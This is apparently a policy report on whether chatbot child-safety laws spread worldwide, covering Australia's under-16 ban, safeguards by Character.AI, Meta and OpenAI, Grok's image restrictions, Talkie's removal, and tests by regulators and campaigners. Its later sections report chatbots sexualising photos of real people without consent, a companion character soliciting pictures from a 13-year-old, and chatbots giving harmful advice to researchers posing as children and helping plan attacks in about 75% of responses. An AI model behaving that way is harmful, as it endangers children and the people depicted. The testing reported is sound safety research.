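Australia's law is a more direct test of what happens when children lose access to a product. In January 2026, about a month after the law took effect, the Australian government said platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s.

The official figure shows that the companies acted on a large scale, but not how many children left. Australia has about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the figure amounts to nearly two accounts per child. Many children had accounts on several platforms, and some of the accounts were presumably duplicates or long abandoned. A child who lost an account could also open another with a false birth date, or keep watching videos on services that don't require an account. The figure is therefore consistent with early reports that teenagers were widely evading the ban.

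The count also doesn't measure whether children moved to other services, including chatbots. Even a rise in chatbot use among Australian 14-year-olds would be weak evidence that the law had moved them, because children in many countries were taking up chatbots at the same time. Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over it, and do the same in New Zealand, where a similar bill has stalled. If chatbot use rose faster among 15-year-olds than among 16-year-olds in Australia after December 2025, but not in New Zealand, the account law would be a likely cause.

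### What carries over to chatbots

Companion chatbots are probably more likely than general-purpose ones to lose users to services that ignore the law. Pornography websites are easy to replace because many offer similar material for free, and small companion apps could likewise pick up teenagers whom a larger company turns away. But a teenager who has talked to the same character for months may not want a substitute, and might use a VPN to get back to the original. Someone who mainly wants help with chemistry homework has less reason to switch apps or use a VPN, because a chatbot's restricted mode for teenagers will usually still help.

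VPNs should also matter less when a company applies a safeguard worldwide. A VPN is the easiest way for a 14-year-old to get round a block on one state or a restriction that applies only in Australia. It doesn't help her if the company restricts suspected children everywhere, because it doesn't make her look like an adult to an age-prediction system.

Changes may spread among chatbots in a way they usually don't among websites, because many smaller apps run on models from a few large companies. If one of those companies trains its model to refuse sexual role-play with children, apps that use it may change too, even if they operate only where no law requires this. The GDPR could have had a similar effect, because a tracking company that closed or changed its service would have disappeared from websites everywhere.

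The historical record is the hardest part of these studies to reproduce for chatbots. Peukert and colleagues used a public archive of how web pages had behaved, and Frankenreiter recovered many old privacy policies from another archive. Researchers cannot put new questions to a chatbot that its company has withdrawn, so they have to record its answers before a law takes effect.

New York's and California's new rules start six months apart, which gives researchers an unusually good opportunity to test whether companies change their products only where a law applies. Researchers could ask chatbots the same questions from teenage test accounts in New York, California, a state with no chatbot law and a country with none, starting before New York's law takes effect in January 2027. If the chatbots changed only for the New York accounts in January and only for the Californian ones in July, companies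 would be offering different versions in different places. If they changed for all the accounts each time, in the ways the new law required, that would be much better evidence of a Brussels effect than any announcement.

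## Safeguards that companies adopted worldwide

Between September 2025 and August 2026, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI announced major changes for teenagers in all or nearly all of the countries they served. In most cases no law required the change.

### Character.AI and Meta remove a feature

Character.AI's users create characters, such as imitations of celebrities or video-game heroes, and talk to them. On 29 October 2025 the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with these characters by 25 November, according to Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Until then it limited under-18s to two hours of these conversations a day and planned to reduce that gradually. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that teenagers would get new features for making videos and stories with the characters.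 The company combined its own age model with outside tools, such as the identity-checking service Persona, to find out who was under 18.

SiliconANGLE (2025) expected about 2 million of Character.AI's 20 million users to leave, though some presumably stayed for the videos and stories. Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that Character.AI's restriction applied there from 25 November, more than three months before the country's chatbot codes took effect.

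The company said it had seen news reports and received questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This implies that better filters would not have been enough. The statement didn't mention lawsuits, but Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) and Bloomberg both did.

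No law required Character.AI to make the change. California's SB 243 was due to take effect in January 2026, but it lets minors use companion chatbots. Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter AB 1064 earlier in October. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act, a bill for a federal ban, the day before Character.AI's announcement. The company is unlikely to have planned such a large change in a day, although it may have known that the bill was coming.

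In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. The company responded the same day with measures against sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

In October 2025, Meta promised to let parents turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with its AI characters from early 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that parents could also block particular characters, but not turn off the general-purpose Meta AI assistant.

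On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in all its apps worldwide, according to KSL's *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally*. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that the suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction identified as probable teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's AI assistant.

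Meta said it paused teenagers' access to its AI characters because it was building a new version with parental controls. The new characters would stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026). This doesn't explain why Meta removed the old characters before the new ones were ready, when three months earlier it had planned to keep the old ones. Oreskovic (2026) notes that Meta disclosed the suspension in an update to an old blog post, a few days before a child-safety trial in New Mexico. The trial explains the timing more convincingly.

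Meta called the suspension temporary, and it is unclear whether the characters had returned for teenagers by December 2026.

### OpenAI builds a teenage version in stages

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in late August 2025. On 16 September OpenAI announced new parental controls and said it was building an age-prediction system, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* notes that a Senate hearing on harm from chatbots was scheduled for the same day. In December OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The American Psychological Association contributed to the principles, according to Dicki's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec with U18 Teen Safety Principles for ChatGPT* (2026).

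OpenAI then introduced age prediction in most of the world on 20 January 2026, but not in the EU. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) said the EU would get it within weeks, "to account for regional requirements". In May, OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* still said only that the system would come to the EU "soon" (the document's date comes from OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA*, 2026). By November the company's help page made no exception for the EU, so age prediction had probably arrived there by then.

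European privacy law seems to explain OpenAI's delay in launching age prediction in the EU better than age-verification rules do. The GDPR restricts how companies use personal data to profile people, and OpenAI's help page tells users how to object to age prediction. The trade publication IT Brief UK attributed the EU expansion to stricter age-verification rules, but those would have been a reason to launch in Europe first. If privacy law caused the delay, European law kept this safeguard from European teenagers for at least three months after most others had it, rather than spreading it to other places.

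On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combined the existing protections with stricter rules on emotional attachment and new study tools. The launch was global, though full availability in Australia was not due until 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to "treat teens like teens", without talking down to them or exposing them to unsuitable material (Ortutay, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) predicted that the launch would revive the debate over whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. OpenAI argues that they will use AI anyway and that the alternative is less safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT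 for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. This is a reasonable argument for a safer homework helper, but a weaker one for a product that teenagers also use for companionship, because a company can withdraw that use, as Character.AI did.

### How OpenAI decides who is a child

The process combines what users say about their age with a guess based on their behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* and the company's announcements, it works like this:

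1. A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teenage version.
2. For other users, a model estimates whether the account belongs to someone under 18. It considers the age the user has stated, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the general topics of conversation.
3. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teenage version. OpenAI also defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.
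4. Predictions can change, so an account may move out of the adult version after months of use. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and the account stays open.
5. An adult who wants to appeal opens the age settings and goes through a check by Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both.
6. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teenage protections and OpenAI stops predicting that person's age. An adult who does nothing can keep using the teenage version.

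None of the signals proves a user's age. A 40-year-old maths teacher who asks about algebra homework every afternoon might look like a 15-year-old, while a 16-year-old who mostly asks about an evening job might look like an adult. The default in step 3 means OpenAI would rather restrict some adults than miss some children. The company hasn't published accuracy figures, so how often it makes either mistake is unknown.

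In January OpenAI promised that users whom it wrongly treated as minors would "always" have a fast, simple way to restore full access. But according to the November help page, adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, while others have to check whether their account offers the option.

Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. New York law requires immediate deletion from January 2027, so seven days may be too long. If OpenAI shortens the period for all users, the New York law will have changed a small part of the system worldwide.

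The appeal process already varies by country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. PC Gamer's *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age* quotes an earlier rule that gave Italians 60 days after a prompt to verify or lose some features. The current help page no longer gives that period but tells users to follow any deadline in a separate notice. Age prediction has spread widely while stricter document checks have stayed local, roughly as the economic theory predicts.

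The teenage version of ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual or violent role-play, and material that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. OpenAI also barred the chatbot from talking romantically, fostering emotional dependence or suggesting that it is conscious or can feel (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The company's head of youth, Lauren Jonas, said the chatbot shouldn't call itself a friend either. The reply to the lonely 15-year-old in the earlier example, "You're my best friend too, and I'd miss you", would therefore break OpenAI's rules in every country.

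Some changes affect features rather than replies. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take breaks, shows them no advertising, and encourages them to work through their homework when they seem to want only the answer. Parents can set quiet hours and receive alerts about possible self-harm or eating disorders, but only if both parent and child agree to link their accounts. OpenAI's employees review flagged conversations before an alert goes out and aim to reach the parent within an hour. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, linked parents can't read the conversations.

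### Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic set their basic age rules before any of the chatbot laws existed. In November 2023, Google opened Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini, to teenagers in most countries, with extra protections. In 2025 it began letting younger children use Gemini through accounts their parents manage.

Anthropic, by contrast, opened Claude to the public in 2023 for adults only, and in December 2025 it still required users to confirm that they were at least 18. It said it disabled accounts once it confirmed that they belonged to minors.

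A company that bans minors, such as Anthropic, doesn't need a teenage version, but it still has to find minors who lie about their age. At least in California, SB 1119 will require Anthropic either to check ages by more than users' own declarations or to protect every user as a child.

### Did the laws cause these changes?

The table shows how the five main changes fare on the same tests. The second column shows the closest legal requirement at the time and whether the company went beyond it.

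| Change | Did a law require it? | What came shortly before | Did it reach places with no such law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | No; California's bills were pending | The Raine lawsuit, about three weeks earlier | Yes |
| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat, November 2025 | No; it went far beyond SB 243, which was not yet in force | Lawsuits over the previous year; a federal bill the day before the announcement | Yes |
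| OpenAI's age prediction, January 2026 | No; SB 243 applies only to minors the company knows about | Seven lawsuits in 2025; SB 243 taking effect on 1 January | Yes, and before it reached the EU |
| Meta's suspension of characters, January 2026 | No; SB 243 doesn't bar minors from using characters | A trial due within days | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Partly; SB 243 required break reminders, and Australia's codes restricted some material | More lawsuits; California's SB 1119, which the governor signed three weeks later | Yes |

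The count of seven lawsuits comes from Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026).

The first four changes don't fit the usual account of the Brussels effect, because no jurisdiction had required them. OpenAI's age prediction may even have increased its legal duties in California, because a company that has predicted a user is 15 will find it harder to argue that it didn't know the user was a minor.

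The dates favour the lawsuits as an explanation less strongly than they seem to, because families were suing so often by late 2025 that a change on almost any date would have followed a lawsuit fairly closely. Wood's study of earlier safety changes has the same problem when it links changes to laws. The Meta trial and the Setzer lawsuit are better evidence, because in each case the company acted within days.

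Supporters of the regulatory explanation can point out that companies prepare for laws in advance. Character.AI's own statement mentioned regulators' questions. By March 2026, Australia was threatening chatbot companies with large fines, Britain was consulting on new rules and Canada was considering some, according to Biometric Update's *Age verification for social media, chatbots go viral with regulators globally*. A company that expects strict rules in several large markets might reasonably build one version for teenagers early instead of waiting for each law.

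ChatGPT for Teens is the best evidence for this view, because its rules closely resemble parts of SB 1119. Both bar the chatbot from simulating romance with a child, claiming to have feelings and encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens when the bill was close to becoming law, and the company's lawyers had surely read it.

OpenAI adopted only some of what California wanted. In its December 2026 description of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI lists break reminders and optional quiet hours, but no default time limits like those in SB 1119. Its parental controls let parents manage memory, so memory is apparently not off for every teenager.

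The product could also have influenced the law. OpenAI's principles for teenagers date from December 2025, and legislators may have found it easier to pass restrictions that a large company already accepted. In that case, the resemblance between the product and the law would be weak evidence of which caused the other.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* called age checks a necessary first step. A company that can tell adults from children can loosen restrictions for adults, so a safeguard for teenagers may also help it sell more to adults. This probably explains much of why OpenAI built age prediction, but not why Meta and Character.AI removed features that teenagers liked.

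Those removals also fit poorly with the economic theory, which predicted that bans on popular features would affect only the places that imposed them. Character.AI ended conversations with perhaps 2 million users worldwide, though no place had banned such conversations. Teenagers may have brought in little money, as they often use free accounts. The company may also have valued avoiding another lawsuit more than keeping those users. It hasn't published figures that would show how much each reason mattered.

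There is no good comparison group of similar companies that nobody had sued, because Anthropic excludes minors and Google was a defendant alongside Character.AI in the Setzer case. Tech Policy Press reported in September 2025 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, already offered what people called a "porn companion". xAI faced the same pending laws as OpenAI, so those laws alone evidently didn't push every company towards caution. However, this is only one company at one moment, and a company with xAI's reputation may care less about bad press.

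Lawsuits and scandals probably prompted most of the changes, and cost probably determined how far they spread. An American lawsuit gives a company a strong reason to protect American teenagers, but a much weaker one to protect teenagers in Brazil or Kenya, whose families are less likely to sue in California. However, once OpenAI has built a version for teenagers, offering it in Brazil costs little, particularly as OpenAI earns no advertising revenue from those accounts. The company would also face severe criticism if it withheld that version and a Brazilian child died.

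On this reading, the main legal influence was the American law of negligence and defective products, which families use to claim damages after a death. Child-safety statutes probably influenced the details, especially by August 2026. They may matter more from now on, because SB 1119 and New York's law require several things that OpenAI has not voluntarily done anywhere. If teenagers outside California also get a two-hour daily limit in July 2027, a lawsuit will be a much less plausible explanation for that limit.

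## Restrictions that companies limited to certain countries

OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI applied their main safeguards for teenagers almost everywhere, but other companies have changed or blocked an AI product only in certain places. The best-known case is Grok, which xAI offers inside the social network X and as a separate app and website.

### Grok's image restrictions

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Governments criticised Grok because people had used it to make sexualised images of women and children, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026).

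On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced two more restrictions:

- Everywhere, the Grok account on X would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.
- Only where such images are illegal, Grok on X would also refuse to generate images of real people in bikinis or underwear.

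By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the Philippines soon did the same. All three restored access within a few weeks, after receiving assurances about safeguards.

The restrictions worked badly at first. Reporters found that the separate Grok app still made pictures that Grok on X refused to make. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues wearing clothes. Grok sexualised the pictures in response to most of their requests, often after they had said the person did not consent.

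The second restriction was easy to limit by country because it applied to a particular output. xAI could enforce it with a filter and a list of places where the images were illegal, without changing the underlying model. The company also had a commercial reason to keep the list short, since it had marketed Grok as less restricted than its competitors.

However, a restriction based on the user's location doesn't protect the person in the picture from users elsewhere. A man in a country where such images are legal could make one of a woman in Britain and post it where her colleagues would see it. Local restrictions make more sense for conversations, because the child they are meant to protect is the user.

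### Talkie disappears from some places and not others

MiniMax, an AI company based in Shanghai, launched the companion app Talkie in 2023. Users talk to AI characters, often with romantic undertones. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the app and its website had roughly 11 million monthly users in October 2026. It was particularly popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico. Australia's eSafety Commissioner warns that anyone can create a character and that young people could come across unsuitable ones.

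Apple's and Google's app stores both rated Talkie 18+, but the app itself barred only children under 14 or under 16, depending on the country. It relied on users to state their own age, so even these lower limits were easy to evade.

In November 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published a joint investigation. Parents in Australia and the United States told the reporters they had found sexually inappropriate and verbally abusive conversations between their children and Talkie characters, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). The reporters also obtained company documents that reportedly showed people spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart. A single session of that length would exceed California's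 coming one-hour limit for children.

Similar complaints had already appeared in Melbourne's Herald Sun. The Australian Psychological Society's *APS in Herald Sun* recounts a mother's report that a character encouraged her 13-year-old daughter to "shower" with it and suggested she upload pictures of herself. A teacher described a grade-five boy who was distraught because his mother had deleted Talkie, and with it "his girlfriend". These accounts are anecdotal, but they show that children well below Talkie's own minimum age were using it.

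Apple removed Talkie worldwide, citing sexual content, after the reporters approached it for comment. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, cites tracking data showing that on 17 and 18 November the app disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that sold it, about a week before the investigation came out. The Express Tribune instead dates the removal to the week of publication. Talkie then blocked web users in Australia and Britain, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026).

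By late November, whether someone could use Talkie depended on their device as well as their country:

| Way of using Talkie | Australia and Britain | Other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New download from Apple | Removed | Removed |
| Copy already on an iPhone | Still working on 25 November | Still working on 25 November |
| Download from Google Play | No removal reported by 24 November | No removal reported by 24 November |
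| Website | Blocked by 27 November | No block reported |

MiniMax doesn't appear to have explained the web block. Regulation could explain why it chose Australia and Britain, since regulators in both countries can impose large fines and Australia's parliament had just passed the Digital Duty of Care Act. But the two news organisations were also based there, so bad press would explain the choice of countries about equally well.

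Either way, neither country was among those where Talkie was reported to be especially popular, so leaving them would cost MiniMax less. Suppose that 2% of Talkie's users were Australian and that each brought in $2 a year (both figures are invented). Australia would then bring in $440,000 a year. The maximum fine under the country's chatbot codes is about US$35 million, so even a 2% chance of being fined that amount each year would cost an average of $700,000 a year. MiniMax would do better to leave, even if checking ages cost it nothing. In the United States, where it probably has far more users, the same calculation could favour staying and improving the age checks.

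### MiniMax's Chinese app

MiniMax offers a separate companion app, Xingye, in China, so it already had two versions of its product when China's ban on virtual partners for minors took effect in July 2026. The Express Tribune lists Xingye among the apps affected.

Talkie still relied on self-declared ages in November, and there is no sign that MiniMax had applied China's ban to it, although the company is based in China and would find it hard to ignore the authorities there. China meets most of the conditions that Bradford's theory sets for a place to spread its rules. Its market is large, its rules are strict, and its authorities can close a service. The missing condition is non-divisibility, because a company with two apps can change only one.

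Talkie, the foreign app, was also too valuable for MiniMax to restrict without good reason. Talkie and Xingye together brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone reported that Xingye had 4.6 million monthly users in December 2025, well under half of Talkie's later figure, so extending China's rules to Talkie would have affected more of MiniMax's users than the rules did in China. MiniMax has since moved towards selling coding and other AI models to businesses, which may make it more willing to give up companion users.

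It isn't clear that Chinese children are safer on Xingye than foreign children are on Talkie. In May, OECD's *AI Virtual Companion Apps Expose Minors to Sexual and Violent Content* (2026) reported that companion apps in China exposed minors to sexual and violent material, lacked effective age verification and induced children to spend money. The report came out two months before the new rules took effect and doesn't single out Xingye. The parents' complaints about Talkie may also describe conversations from before July. A fair comparison would require testing both apps with children's accounts after the rules took effect.

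Other Chinese companies responded more drastically. ByteDance and Alibaba disabled humanlike agents and agent customisation on their apps, which angered many users who had become attached to virtual characters. Both companies have large businesses besides companion chatbots, so they stood to lose proportionally much less than MiniMax by removing these features.

### Local age checks and withdrawals

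Companies often introduce age checks only where a law requires them. Since 24 February 2026, Apple has blocked people in Australia, Brazil and Singapore from downloading apps rated 18+ unless it has confirmed they are adults, according to MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026). Apple also provided tools for developers facing new age-check and parental-consent duties in Utah and Louisiana.

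Apple's Australian deadline was 9 September, according to Information Age's *Apple begins App Store age checks in Australia*. Apple acted more than six months early but limited the checks to three countries, and its choice of countries suggests that it was still responding to their laws. *Information Age* describes the three countries as proving grounds for Apple's technology, so the checks may eventually spread. That would look like a Brussels effect, except that Apple would first have built the system and seen how customers reacted.

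Australian children reached Talkie despite its 18+ rating. Some may have downloaded it before February, and others could have used the website, an Android phone or a parent's Apple account. Apple hasn't explained its "reasonable methods" of confirming age, so some children may also have passed the check.

Some smaller companies have left a country's market rather than check users' ages. Civitai, an American website for sharing AI image models, blocked British users in July 2025, when the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties took effect. It said the Act's requirements were too burdensome for a company of its size.

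The scope of the age check matters as well as its cost. In August 2025 the small social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi, where a new state law required it to check everyone's age and get parental consent for minors. Within the same few weeks, it chose to comply with Britain's law, which let it limit checks to people who wanted adult material or certain features such as private messages. Legislators who want small companies to comply rather than leave should probably require checks only for the risky parts of a service.

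When a company restricts its product, customers may also move to smaller competitors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in June that small developers were gaining Character.AI's former users, and that one platform collected no data on users' ages. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented a bereaved mother in a case against Character.AI, called this "a race to the bottom". A developer whose whole business is romantic role-play has a lot to lose by restricting it anywhere, and may be too obscure for bad press to hurt it much.

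In the EU, the clearest delays to AI features concern privacy. OpenAI released age prediction there late, apparently because of data-protection law. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after the Irish privacy regulator objected to its plans to train AI on users' posts. EU child-safety rules don't seem to have kept out any major chatbot feature so far. This fits the Digital Services Act's focus on managing risk, because companies can respond with safeguards they already use elsewhere.

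### How app stores override national differences

Apple's removal of Talkie stopped new iPhone downloads of the app in all 51 countries, although their laws on chatbots differ widely. None of the ten laws compared earlier applies in two of those countries, the Philippines and Mexico. No regulator could have stopped downloads in all 51 countries alone, and Apple did so before Australia had passed its duty of care.

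Apple has also set a worldwide age rating for romantic chatbots. Since 16 November 2026, developers have had to declare whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. EconoTimes' *Apple Sets 18+ Minimum for Apps With Dating or Relationship Features* (2026) gives a deadline of 12 January 2027 for all apps. According to Rechsteiner's *App Store* (2026), Apple did this partly to match local rules. If so, laws in a few places have helped to change a rating everywhere, even for developers with no users in those places.

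The new rule probably didn't cause Talkie's removal, which came a day or two after these declarations began. Talkie already had the 18+ rating, and Apple's stated reason was sexual content. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* bars graphic sexual content from the App Store for users of any age.

Apple uses its power at three levels, and the result becomes more local at each one:

1. Apple bans certain content, such as graphic sex, from its store worldwide.
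2. It gives romantic companions at least an adult rating everywhere, but adjusts the label to local rules. The rating is A18 in Brazil and 19+ in South Korea.
3. It requires proof of adulthood before a download only in some countries.

A 15-year-old in Australia has to get past Apple's age check to download a romantic companion app rated 18+. In a country without the check, the rating may do little to stop a 15-year-old unless her parents have turned on Apple's parental controls.

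The rating could also affect general-purpose chatbots. Apple's definition covers any "conversational companion" that engages in romantic exchanges, and each app has a single rating in a given country. Apple has a separate category for social media apps that switch off social features for under-13s, but no equivalent for chatbots that offer romance only to adults. If a company added romantic role-play for verified adults, its whole app might be rated 18+, which would block new teenage users from the iPhone version in Australia. The company would then have to choose between offering romance to adults and homework help to teenagers, or put them in separate apps.

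App stores can also lower the cost of offering different versions in different places, which is part of the decision rule described earlier. Apple provides a tool that lets an app request a user's age range, so a small developer doesn't have to build its own age check for Utah or Brazil. Apple can therefore help AI products vary with local law, even though removing an app everywhere makes them more alike.

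Relying on Apple to protect children has serious weaknesses. Apple removed Talkie in 2024 over objectionable user-created material, but MiniMax launched a new version in 2025, which Apple removed only after reporters asked about it. The removal also stopped new adult users from downloading the app, though most child-safety laws would not have restricted them. Voters in the Philippines or Mexico can't change Apple's rules, and a developer that Apple treats unfairly has fewer protections than it would have in court.

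Apple's control is also incomplete. Google Play, where people had downloaded Talkie more than 50 million times, kept offering the app for at least several days after Apple removed it. Neither company controls what people open in a web browser. EU competition law requires Apple to allow alternative app marketplaces on iPhones, and under Apple's rules, apps it won't sell because of graphic content may appear there. iPhone owners in the EU may therefore have access to explicit companion apps that Apple keeps out of its store.

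## Tests of chatbots and age checks in use

Companies announce safeguards far more often than they report how well those safeguards work. Regulators can check by making a company answer questions, and researchers can check by posing as children and recording the replies.

### What four companion companies told Australia

On 16 October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent transparency notices, which are legally binding demands to explain safety measures, to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers, which cover July to September 2025. eSafety asked how each company checked ages, enforced its own terms and responded to talk of self-harm. It also asked about training data, filters on prompts and replies, safety staff, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

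| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust age check | No | No | No | No |
| Action on finding an under-age user | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |
| Referred users to help when it detected self-harm in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models with no check of prompts for new child abuse material | 0% | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Models with no check of replies for such material | 0% | 11% | 50% | 89% |
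| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

("New" material is material that isn't yet in the databases of known abuse images.)

Character.AI did best, but it had only one safety worker for every 540,000 of its roughly 20 million users. Nomi had seven staff in total and said they shared the safety work. The entry for Chai on self-harm is uncertain because Chai said it switched such conversations to a model that offered "resources and de-escalation", but eSafety concluded, without explaining the discrepancy, that Chai didn't direct users to help.

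Complaint counts are a poor guide to which app is safest. Over the three months Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography and Nomi received none, but Character.AI is much larger and had moderators to deal with reports.

eSafety also asked how often the companies' detection tools made mistakes, and none of the four gave a full set of figures. Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, Chai answered "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said its monitoring methods didn't produce an error rate. The companies apparently didn't know how well their own filters worked, or at least not in a form that a regulator could compare.

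eSafety didn't test any of the answers. Admissions are still fairly credible, because a company has no reason to invent a lack of safety staff, but claims that a filter covers every model deserve more caution. Commissioner Julie Inman Grant seems to agree. In a statement marking her 10 years in the role, she called for powers to examine companies' systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

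The findings also have little bearing on the chatbots that most children use. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 5% had used Character.AI and no more than 1% had used each of the other three. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), which contains briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, explains that ChatGPT and Grok received no notices because eSafety generally limits a round to four companies to avoid delaying the results.

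### What the companies changed

Several changes followed, and some applied only in Australia.

| Company | Change | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chub AI | Withdrew its service on 1 October 2025 | Australia |
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Worldwide |
| Character.AI | Introduced age checks in early 2026 | Reported for Australia |
| Chai | Ended free access by 8 March 2026 | Australia |
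| Chai | Began redirecting prompts about certain harms | Not stated |
| Nomi | Told every character to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm | Apparently worldwide |
| Nomi | Promised further age checks | Not stated |

Chub AI and Chai restricted access only in Australia, while Nomi changed how its characters behave, apparently for everyone. This is roughly the pattern the economic theory predicts. Character.AI's Australian age checks are harder to classify because the company had already announced its own age model for users worldwide.

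Chub AI left Australia two weeks before the formal notice, when eSafety was already discussing child protection with it. It had blocked explicit companions for Australians since July, but showed users a message in their place that included the advice "Please use a VPN". Chai made its change a day before Australia's chatbot codes took effect. A paid subscription is a crude age check, because many children have no payment card but could use a parent's.

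The Character.AI notice may have had a wider effect. Thirteen days after receiving it, the company announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s and cited questions from regulators as a reason. However, eSafety put Character.AI's Australian audience at nearly 160,000 monthly users, less than 1% of the total. The notice is therefore unlikely to have caused the change alone, especially as American families were already suing the company.

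### Researchers who posed as children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025. Its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, one interested in self-harm, one in extreme dieting and one in drugs. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis. AI Gave Them Harmful Advice* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that they sent 20 prewritten prompts as each teenager and that ChatGPT gave harmful answers about half the time. The researchers only had to enter a birth date to open an account, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

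CCDH also compared two generations of OpenAI's models and found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of GPT-4's, according to slides on the site of Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online-safety programme. GPT-5 invited the user to continue in 99% of responses, compared with 9% for GPT-4. A newer model is therefore not necessarily safer for children, though CCDH decided what counted as harmful and others might define it differently.

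Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, tests chatbots with psychiatrists at Stanford, using accounts modelled on teenagers (Torney 2025, *Testimony of Robbie Torney*). In tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and similar apps, the companion chatbots readily supported decisions such as dropping out of school or moving out without a plan (CSBA, *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*). *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* describes a later study in which the group tested four leading chatbots on 13 mental-health conditions, using both single questions and longer conversations. Meta objected that the testing ended before the company introduced important updates (Education Week 2025).

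The largest of the campaigners' tests was about violence. In November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN asked 10 chatbots for help with attacks such as school shootings and bombings, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). The testers posed as 13-year-old boys, American in some conversations and Irish in others. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports 720 responses across 18 scenarios, which works out to four per scenario from each chatbot. About 75% of the responses gave usable help and about 12% discouraged violence, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*.

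ASIS International reported that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. These differences make it hard for the companies that failed to claim that better safeguards were technically impossible.

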